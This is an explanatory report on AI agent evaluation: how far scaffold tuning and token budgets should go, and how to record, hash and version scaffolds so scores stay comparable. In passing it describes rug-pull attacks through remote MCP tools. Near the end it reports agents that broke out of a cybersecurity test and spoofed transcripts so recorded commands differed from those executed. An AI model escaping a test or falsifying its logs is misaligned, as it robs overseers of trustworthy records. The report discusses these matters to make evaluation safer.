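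Reserving part of a small benchmark for testing can leave too few tasks for a precise score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, plus a handful for first experiments. For the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, this would leave 18 to 27 for the final score, so the score's standard error could be 10 to 12 percentage points. It may be better to tune on a different set of tasks and keep the whole benchmark for the final test. Kwa and colleagues did this for their shortest tasks, writing the prompt using a separate development set.

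The reason for stopping is most useful when it follows a stated rule. McFadyen and colleagues treated a model as having levelled off if its score was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the budget:

```
[score at full budget − score at half budget] / log10(2)  <  1 point
```

To count as levelled off, a model had to gain less than 0.3 points from the last doubling of the budget, since log10(2) is about 0.3. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one success in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4, so a single success can decide whether a model counts as still improving. On FrontierMath, with 12 problems, one such success adds 1.7 points, so a model levelled off only if none of its 60 attempts first succeeded in the second half. The rule is clear and checkable, but a plateau on so few tasks is weak evidence that more tokens wouldn't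 help.

A plateau in performance as tokens increase also doesn't mean that the search for a better scaffold is complete. In a simulated 32-step network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview both stopped improving before 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet was too weak to get further, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high but incomplete share of the steps. A different scaffold might have helped either model.

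### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls it an "initial public draft" of "preliminary best practices" for evaluating language models and AI agents. The comment period ended on 31 March, but the International Network's guidance still linked to the initial draft in July.

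The International Network brings together the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Its guidance builds on NIST's draft, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation", and gives outside evaluators more specific advice about it. The Network asks them to record every setting they tried, including those they rejected, and to explain their final choice. It also asks them to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and to tune on different data from the data used for the final score.

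These requests cover much of what a reader needs to judge an elicitation claim. However, the guidance formally excludes tests of agents, although it describes many of its practices as applicable to them. For scaffold design, the International Network refers evaluators to NIST's draft and other work, including a METR protocol. The guidance's request for records of discarded settings therefore applies to discarded scaffolds only by analogy.

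The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for model developers. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Evaluators can't reproduce an agent's score without the scaffold that produced it, so the reproducibility requirement implies keeping at least the final scaffold. Reproducibility alone doesn't require a record of the rejected variants, because another evaluator can obtain the same score without them.

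### Locked and tuned scaffolds

An evaluator comparing models usually wants a locked scaffold, with the same version used for all of them. But finding the most a model can do requires tuning the scaffold to that model, because results from a poorly suited prompt show little about what the model could do with a better one. The International Network accepts both approaches. It advises always using the same scoring rules for every model, but says that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test.

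Suppose two models get these scores (the figures are invented):

| | Locked scaffold | Tuned scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 45 | 50 |

A company that plans to use the locked scaffold should prefer model B, while a regulator worried about any model that can reach 55% should worry about model A. The two need different columns of the table. The table doesn't show that model A has the higher maximum, because the evaluator may have spent three weeks tuning for A and two days for B.

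The main argument against publishing both scores is that the tuned column looks like a ranking of models but partly reflects how much each model was tuned. Readers and companies also tend to quote the higher figure without its conditions, as happened with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Tuning also costs money, and METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model even once, so a small evaluator may have to choose one kind of score.

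If a report leaves out the tuned score, a low score under a locked scaffold can look reassuring when it only reflects a poor match between scaffold and model. Readers also need the locked score to tell whether a new model is better than the last one or has only received more tuning. Pimpale and colleagues kept their two forecasts separate for this reason. The forecast for simple scaffolds used a single scaffold, while the one for the best known scaffolds followed the public frontier but combined results from many different scaffolds.

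The case for reporting both tuned and untuned scores is stronger for safety decisions, provided that the tuned score is reported with the effort spent on each model. An evaluator who only ranks models for everyday use can skip tuning.

A compromise is to give every model the same small set of scaffolds and the same number of tuning rounds, then report its best result alongside its result with the locked scaffold. Every model then goes through the same procedure, even though the final scaffolds may differ. Picking the best of several scores still inflates the results, but by a similar amount for models with similarly noisy scores. A final run on separate tasks would remove this inflation. The comparison is fairer but still not neutral, because the set of scaffolds may suit one developer's models better than another's.

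A similar compromise is possible for token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. A reader can then compare two models at 1 million tokens and also see whether either is still improving at 10 million.

### When an old claim stops holding

A change to the scaffold can disprove a claim about what a model can't do, even if the model stays the same. For example, OpenAI's changes to the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, so the old score was not the model's limit.

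Ben Sghaier and colleagues found with Qwen Code that scaffolds don't improve every model steadily. The date of a claim is therefore a poor guide to how much it now underestimates the model, and retesting the model with a bridge run is the only reliable way to find out.

Falling prices can weaken an elicitation claim even if nobody builds a new scaffold. A budget of 50 million tokens per task might be too expensive for most criminals when a model comes out and affordable two years later. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at low budgets about misuse by people with fewer resources. If the original evaluator published scores at several budgets, a reader could update the claim by looking up the score at a higher budget, without rerunning the evaluation.

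The risk that a better scaffold will reveal a dangerous ability lasts longest for open-weight models. A company that serves a model only through its own API can restrict or withdraw it if this happens, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep trying new scaffolds indefinitely. A claim about an open-weight model therefore has to allow for future scaffolds, which calls for a wider margin between the best score found and the level that would be dangerous.

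Every elicitation claim should state its date, the conditions it covers and a rule for when to retest. One possible interval is six months, the period covered by METR's risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An evaluator could also retest whenever a new scaffold beats the recorded one on the tuning tasks by more than the variation between runs, or whenever the price of tokens falls by a set amount. Either rule works only if the evaluator can still run the old scaffold and knows which version produced the original score.

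## How to identify and version a scaffold

An evaluator can rerun an old scaffold only if they saved enough information to rebuild it. A product name and release number are rarely enough, because users can change many settings without changing the release. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* gives the example of Claude Code, which by default stops a shell command after 120 seconds but lets users raise the limit to 600. Two evaluators using the same release could therefore run the same slow test suite and have it finish for one but time out for the other.

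### What to record

The scaffold record below is for a bug-fixing agent. It first lists the model and the dataset, which most evaluators already identify, and then each part of the scaffold.

| Part | What to store | An error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated snapshot, host, API, numerical precision | The host replaced the model but kept its name |
| Dataset | Release, list of task IDs, environment images | Two scores under one benchmark name cover different tasks |
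| Scaffold code | Commit, plus any uncommitted edits | Someone tested a locally patched copy |
| Dependencies | Lock file and container image | An upgraded library handles a tool error differently |
| Prompt templates | Files and their hashes | A developer added a length limit to the system prompt |
| Prompts as sent | Full text of each request | The scaffold loaded a stray instruction file |
| Tool definitions as sent | Final JSON for each provider | Conversion dropped a restriction on arguments |
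| Tool code | Commit or image for each tool | A search tool returns fewer results under the same description |
| Parser | Version, rules, share of calls rejected | A new model fails because of stray commas |
| Context policy | Limit with its unit, and what the scaffold keeps, cuts or summarises | The limit counts characters in one run and tokens in another |
| Sampling settings | Values in force, including defaults and reasoning effort | A release changed the default temperature |
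| Retries | Error types, number of attempts, waiting times | Refused requests count as wrong answers |
| Budgets | Limits on tokens, turns, time, cost and submissions | The newer model had longer to work |

A commit in Git, the usual version-control system, identifies one exact state of the code. It doesn't cover edits that exist only on the evaluator's machine, such as Starace's patches for a defective software kit. A lock file lists the exact version of every library the scaffold uses, and a container image is a saved copy of the whole software environment.

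A dataset name can be as ambiguous as a scaffold name. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI also changed the list of tests for one task, so two evaluations with the same task IDs may still use different tests.

Scaffolds often rewrite tool definitions to suit a provider. For example, if a definition uses the keyword `additionalProperties` to forbid extra arguments and the provider rejects that keyword, the scaffold may remove it. The model then receives a looser definition than the one in the source code. Evaluators can record this difference by saving each request just before it leaves their machine. The provider may still reformat the request on its own servers, where evaluators can't see the change.

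The share of tool calls the parser rejects is worth storing along with its rules. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, reports that its scaffold rejected 3.3% of tool calls across 14 models, and also gives rates for individual models. If the rate jumped with a new model, the evaluator would have reason to suspect the parser before blaming the model.

Retry rules need to be recorded exactly because short descriptions can mislead. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes its minimal scaffold as having "no retry logic", but the specification in its appendix allows one retry after a malformed reply. These statements can both be true if the first refers only to failed tool calls. Someone rebuilding the scaffold from the short description would probably leave out the retry.

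### Templates and the text as sent

A prompt template has gaps that the scaffold fills in when a run starts:

```
You are fixing a bug in a software repository.
Today's date is {date}.
{project_instructions}
```

Developers edit and version the template, but the model receives only the finished text. The date in that text changes every day, and the project instructions come from whatever file the scaffold finds in the working directory. Claude Code, for example, loads project and user instructions from files named CLAUDE.md and can keep a memory file across sessions. If an evaluator forgets to delete the memory file between tasks, the agent may start the second task with notes from the first. The mistake would show up only in the finished text, because the template would be the same in both runs.

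Storing only the sent text causes the opposite problem. Every task and every date produces a different text, and a reader can't easily tell which differences the developers intended. With hashes of both, the evaluator can narrow down the cause:

| Template hash | Hash of the opening text as sent | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The model received the same opening text |
| Same | Different | A date, file or remote tool description changed |
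| Different | Same | Someone reorganised the template without changing the result |
| Different | Different | Someone edited the template, and other inserted text may also have changed |

The evaluator should hash the system prompt and tool definitions in the first request separately from the task, so that 500 different bug reports don't produce 500 different hashes. Using a fixed date also keeps the hash from changing unnecessarily. Later requests include the model's own replies, which will differ between runs, so the evaluator should store these requests but not compare their hashes.

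### Hashing a tool definition

The same JSON definition can appear with different spacing and with its keys in a different order. To avoid treating these as different definitions, the evaluator first puts the JSON into a standard form, for instance with keys in alphabetical order and no spaces between elements. A small shell tool then looks like this:

```
{"description":"Run one shell command.","name":"bash","parameters":{"properties":{"command":{"type":"string"}},"required":["command"],"type":"object"}}
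```

A hash function turns this text into a short code. Adler-32, a simple checksum that Python can compute with its built-in `zlib` library, is enough to show the principle. Changing "one" to "a" in the description gives a different result:

| Description | Adler-32 |
|---|---|
| Run one shell command. | `a453349e` |
| Run a shell command. | `237c33bd` |

Adler-32 is too weak for a real record, because different texts can easily share a value. The usual choice is SHA-256, which produces 64 hexadecimal digits. Nobody has found two different texts with the same SHA-256 value.

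The edit could conceivably matter, since "one" might discourage the model from joining several commands together. But the hash shows only that the text changed, not what changed or whether the score will move. A one-word edit alters the hash as thoroughly as a complete rewrite, so the evaluator has to keep the text as well.

A scaffold can change without a change in its release number. If version 2.4.0 reads its tool definitions from a configuration file, an evaluator can edit that file and still truthfully report version 2.4.0. Conversely, a new release number does not necessarily mean a relevant change. SWE-bench gives this warning about the mini-SWE-agent releases it uses to identify the scaffold on its bash-only leaderboard, because the repository contains other components too.

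Standardising the JSON also discards the original order of the keys, which is part of the model's input. That order probably matters little, as Liu and colleagues found when they rearranged arguments for Qwen3-4B, but a result from one model may not hold for others. With very little extra effort, an evaluator can store two hashes, one of the standardised JSON and one of the exact text sent to the model.

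To get a single identifier for the whole scaffold, the evaluator can hash each part, list the hashes in a fixed order, and hash the list. If two scaffold hashes differ, comparing the lists shows which part changed. The hashed parts should not include passwords, random session numbers or anything else that differs in every run, or no two runs would match.

### Release numbers and small edits

Many projects number their releases in three parts, such as 2.4.1. By convention, the first number goes up for changes that break existing uses, the second for new features, and the third for bug fixes. This helps programmers decide whether an upgrade will break their code, but it is a poor guide to how much benchmark scores will change. A bug fix to the parser may turn many failed tool calls into successful ones, while a large new feature may never run during the benchmark.

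Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for the Inspect framework, follows this convention for its software package. Its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* puts scorer fixes in the third number, although a scorer fix can change every result. The collection therefore gives each task a separate version made of a number and a letter, such as 3-A. According to its *Task Versioning* page, the number goes up when a change could make new results not comparable with old ones, and the letter changes when old commands for running the task might no longer work. Reasons to raise the number include changes to prompts and templates.

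This is a better rule for evaluators because it doesn't depend on how large an edit looks, but it can be expensive to follow. MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, went from version 3-A to 4-B within a week in February 2026. The new version raised the time limit for each sample to 6 minutes, and Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that a later model's higher score could come partly or wholly from the extra time. After a change like this, evaluators have to re-run the old models or keep using the old version for new ones.

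A scaffold that changes several times a week would quickly accumulate such version numbers. Developers could issue fewer by exempting edits that look harmless, but Lin and colleagues' editing agent was poor at predicting what its edits would break. In Qwen Code, a change in only the third part of the version number coincided with a 7-point rise, though the rise could have been due to chance.

The third number in recent Claude Code versions can be a poor guide to how much has changed. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, reports using version 2.1.123, while *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests everyday workflows, reports using 2.1.220. Readers can't safely assume that a model scores the same under both, even though the usual convention is that such versions differ only in bug fixes.

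Three-part version numbers are still useful for naming releases and finding them again. They don't show that scores from different releases are comparable, because the people who assign the numbers usually haven't tested that.

### Identity and comparability

Two runs use the same scaffold if all the parts in their records match. Matching records are neither necessary nor sufficient for the runs' scores to be comparable. A release that changes only the colours of the interface has a new commit, but scores under the old and new releases should be comparable. The same scaffold can also give different results, as in Zhu and colleagues' comparison of saved and live web pages. On one question, the agent using live pages had every request refused by a school's website and used up its 20 steps without answering. With saved pages, the same agent found the answer in 8 steps.

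Evaluators can check whether two scaffolds are identical by comparing their hashes. To claim that two different versions produce comparable scores, they need evidence, and the claim applies only to particular models and tasks, within a stated margin. For example, an evaluator might claim that moving from version 2.4.0 to 2.4.1 changes a certain model's score on SWE-bench Verified by less than 2 points.

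To support such a claim, the evaluator has to choose the margin in advance and show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. A non-significant difference is not enough. With run noise like Qwen Code's, a test on 500 tasks would look like this:

| Runs of each version | 95% margin of error, points | Largest observed difference that passes, points | Chance of passing if the versions are equally good |
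|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 | None | 0% |
| 5 | ±1.4 | 0.6 | about 63% |
| 10 | ±1.0 | 1.0 | about 96% |

Running each version ten times takes 10,000 attempts for one model, almost three times as many as Ben Sghaier and colleagues made across all 35 releases of Qwen Code. Reusing stored runs of the old version would halve the number of new attempts, but evaluators could still run such a test for only a few important versions.

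An evaluator can check an edit to a scaffold without calling the model. The evaluator feeds the model's replies and the tool results from old runs through the new scaffold, then compares the requests it would have sent with the original ones. If they all match, the edit made no difference in those runs. A mismatch doesn't prove that the score would change, but it shows which runs to look at. The check can miss an edit that affects only situations absent from the old runs, and it can't test changes to the tools themselves, because it reuses their old results.

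Small changes can add up over many releases, so the evaluator should test each release against the same reference version rather than the previous release. If the difference exceeds the margin, the evaluator needs bridge runs or a new series of scores.

### A numbered specification for everyone

Zhu and colleagues would avoid most of these tests with a common specification for scaffolds and environments. Every score would be labeled with the specification's release number, and nobody would directly compare scores from different releases. They cite MLPerf, a benchmark of AI hardware, as a precedent.

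They also want an open process for revising the specification, with public proposals, comment periods and written decisions. Each revision would have to address a documented problem in evaluation, not just someone's taste. They acknowledge that the field has no standards body with the authority to run this process.

The more often the specification changes, the more re-runs this ban will require. The ban is also stricter than the evidence justifies, since some revisions will have no measurable effect. Allowing an exception when a test has shown that scores are comparable within a stated margin would avoid some re-runs and keep the ban's protection.

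Another part of the proposal is too lenient. Zhu and colleagues let researchers use their own scaffolds if these share a fixed model interface, tool-call path and memory format, and they expect the scores to remain directly comparable. But two scaffolds could meet all three conditions and still have different system prompts and tool definitions, which Liu and colleagues' results suggest could change a score by tens of points. A score would therefore need an identifier for the actual scaffold as well as the number of the specification that the scaffold follows.

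### The Harness Card

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a form, the Harness Card, that evaluators would submit with each score. It divides the scaffold into seven layers. The right-hand column shows how the paper fills in the card for its own full scaffold:

| Layer | What it covers | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker runner, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
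| Tool | Tool list, schemas, error format | Task-relevant tools, minimal schema, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens, older steps summarised, five steps retrieved |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping, retries, delegation | Three attempts with growing delays, return to earlier states |
| Observability | Logs, traces and saved states | Full logs, ten saved states |
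| Verification | Parsing, validation and self-checks | Self-checks, output validation, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions, secrets and human approval | List of permitted actions |

The card is much easier to read than a list of hashes. A reader comparing two cards could see that only one scaffold summarises old steps, and would know where to look for the cause of a score gap.

However, it can't establish that two scaffolds are the same, because its minimum fields don't include a commit, version number or hash. Many different sets of tool definitions would fit the description "minimal schema". The minimum fields also omit the system prompt text and the sampling settings, both of which can affect scores. The paper lists some model settings separately, such as a maximum output of 4,096 tokens, and otherwise uses each provider's defaults, which the provider may later change.

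An evaluator can fix this by adding the scaffold's hash to the card and storing the full record behind it. Ideally, the evaluator would generate the card from the configuration files. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* recommends this because separately maintained documents soon become outdated.

That paper also proposes recording changes within a run, which a card filled in once per release would miss. Its specification covers what the developer shipped, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of the run, any important changes during it, and the configuration and outcome at the end. For each change, the record includes the old and new values, who or what requested it, and whether anyone authorised it. Recording changes matters most for agents that can edit their own tools or instructions, but recording the starting configuration is useful for any scaffold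 with user settings.

### What evaluators already record

SWE-bench identifies its scaffold by mini-SWE-agent release number. This simple method works well because the scaffold is small, public and easy to reinstall. The number identifies the scaffold as long as nobody edits the configuration, but results from different releases may not be comparable, as the break between versions 1 and 2 shows.

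Inspect logs include the task version and the versions of the main software packages. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* treats two results as comparable if they have the same task version. They are comparable only if the scaffold is also the same, because changing the scaffold does not change the task version. The log therefore needs a scaffold identifier next to the task version.

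Lau and colleagues explain that Harbor keeps tasks, scaffolds and models separate, so an evaluator can change one without rewriting the others. This makes a Harbor configuration a convenient basis for a record, but a scaffold's name in the configuration may not identify its version. In the *CHI-Bench* experiments, Harbor's setup scripts installed whichever release of each open-source scaffold was current that day, so running the same configuration a month later could install a different release.

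*CHI-Bench* lists the versions used for all 6,750 trials, including those of the evaluation framework, the sandbox and the model that graded the answers. The team also saved the exact library versions and container identifiers. One entry, OpenAI's Agents SDK 0.13.6, is marked as customised by the team, so anyone who installed the unmodified release would get a different scaffold.

*Harness-Bench* shows how to report settings compactly. It lists each scaffold's version, the temperature (1.0), the context threshold (200,000 tokens) and the turn limit (150). Each scaffold used its own default context management, so a reader would have to find the listed release of that scaffold to learn what happened when the history grew too long.

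Some papers now cite scaffolds by exact release. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) lists mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6 and Harbor 0.22.0 in its references. Ben Sghaier and colleagues want all researchers who evaluate coding agents to report the scaffold version. This takes little work compared with running the tests, and it at least tells readers which software to install. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* identifies leaderboards and large buyers as the main route to making fuller records common, because they could make disclosure a condition of inclusion or purchase.

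### Self-updating and closed scaffolds

If a scaffold updates itself, the evaluator should turn off updates, install a chosen version, and save the installed package. Recording the version at the start and end of each run would catch an update that happened anyway. If the evaluator can't turn updates off, they can block access to the update server or at least discard runs in which the version changed.

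An evaluator who lacks the source code can still hash the installed program and log the requests it sends. These records are often enough to recover the system prompt and tool definitions. They won't show why the scaffold shortened the history at a certain point, and they may not be enough to rebuild the scaffold after the vendor withdraws it.

*Claw-Eval* avoids commercial scaffolds, arguing that other people can't reproduce a score once the product updates. It uses its own open scaffold instead, with the same code for every model. This is the safer choice for comparing models, though a score for a closed product can still be useful to buyers if it includes a date and version.

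Prompts that a provider adds on its own servers are harder to identify, because they never pass through the evaluator's machine. The evaluator can record the time of each run and any version identifier the provider returns, and should mark the prompt as unknown instead of leaving the field blank. Repeating a small, fixed set of tasks every week may reveal a large change, but a stable score is weak evidence that the prompt has stayed the same.

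### Remote tools that change

Many agents load tools from remote servers, often through MCP. The server's operator can change a tool's description or behaviour at any time without changing the scaffold. Security researchers call it a rug-pull attack when someone makes a tool harmful after users have approved it and the tool keeps its permissions. Even a well-intentioned update can invalidate a comparison between evaluation runs.

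Hashing the list of tools at the start of every run catches changes in their names, descriptions and parameters. The scaffold can stop if the hash differs from the recorded one. Hashing doesn't catch a tool that keeps its description but returns different results, so the evaluator also has to store the results or use a fixed copy of the service. *BankerToolBench*, by Lau and colleagues, takes the second approach. It ties each task to a historical date, and its financial data tools return only information available at that time.

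Fixed copies are less realistic than live services and don't suit tests of how an agent handles current information. In a live test, the evaluator should run the models being compared at about the same time and publish the dates. A website may still respond differently to two runs on the same day, so saving the responses helps explain odd results.

### Secret prompts

Some evaluators have good reasons not to publish a prompt. It might show people how to get dangerous help from a model, or contain details of a private test. Vendors also treat prompts as trade secrets. In these cases the evaluator can publish the prompt's hash and show the text confidentially to an auditor, who hashes it and checks that the result matches the published hash.

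Readers can use the prompt's hash to check whether two scores used the same prompt, but they can't judge the prompt from it. The hash also prevents the evaluator from later showing the auditor a different prompt from the one they committed to. It doesn't prove that the scaffold sent this prompt during the test, so the auditor also needs the run logs.

If a prompt is short or predictable, an outsider could discover it by hashing guesses until one matches the published hash. The evaluator can make this impractical by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing and keeping the string secret. Readers can still see when the prompt changes if the evaluator uses the same string for later versions.

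The evaluator has to keep the original text safe, since nobody can recover it from the hash. The logs also have to be out of the agent's reach, so a separate program that the agent can't edit should write them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained spoofed passages, and the agents had shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from those that ran.

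### Reporting a score with its identifiers

The full record is too long for a results table, but the main identifiers fit into one sentence that leads readers to it. In this example, the names, scores and identifiers are invented, and "scaffold hash" means the hash of the list covering every part of the scaffold:

> ExampleModel-2 (snapshot 2026-08-14, developer's API, high reasoning effort, temperature 1.0) solved 61.4% of 484 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (task list `3be1…`), ±0.7 points for run noise over ten runs. It used ExampleAgent 2.4.1 (commit `7d30b2f`, scaffold hash `91c4…`) with at most 150 turns, 2 million tokens and 60 minutes per task. Ten runs of each version showed that scores under ExampleAgent 2.4.0 and 2.4.1 are comparable to within 2 points for this model and these tasks.
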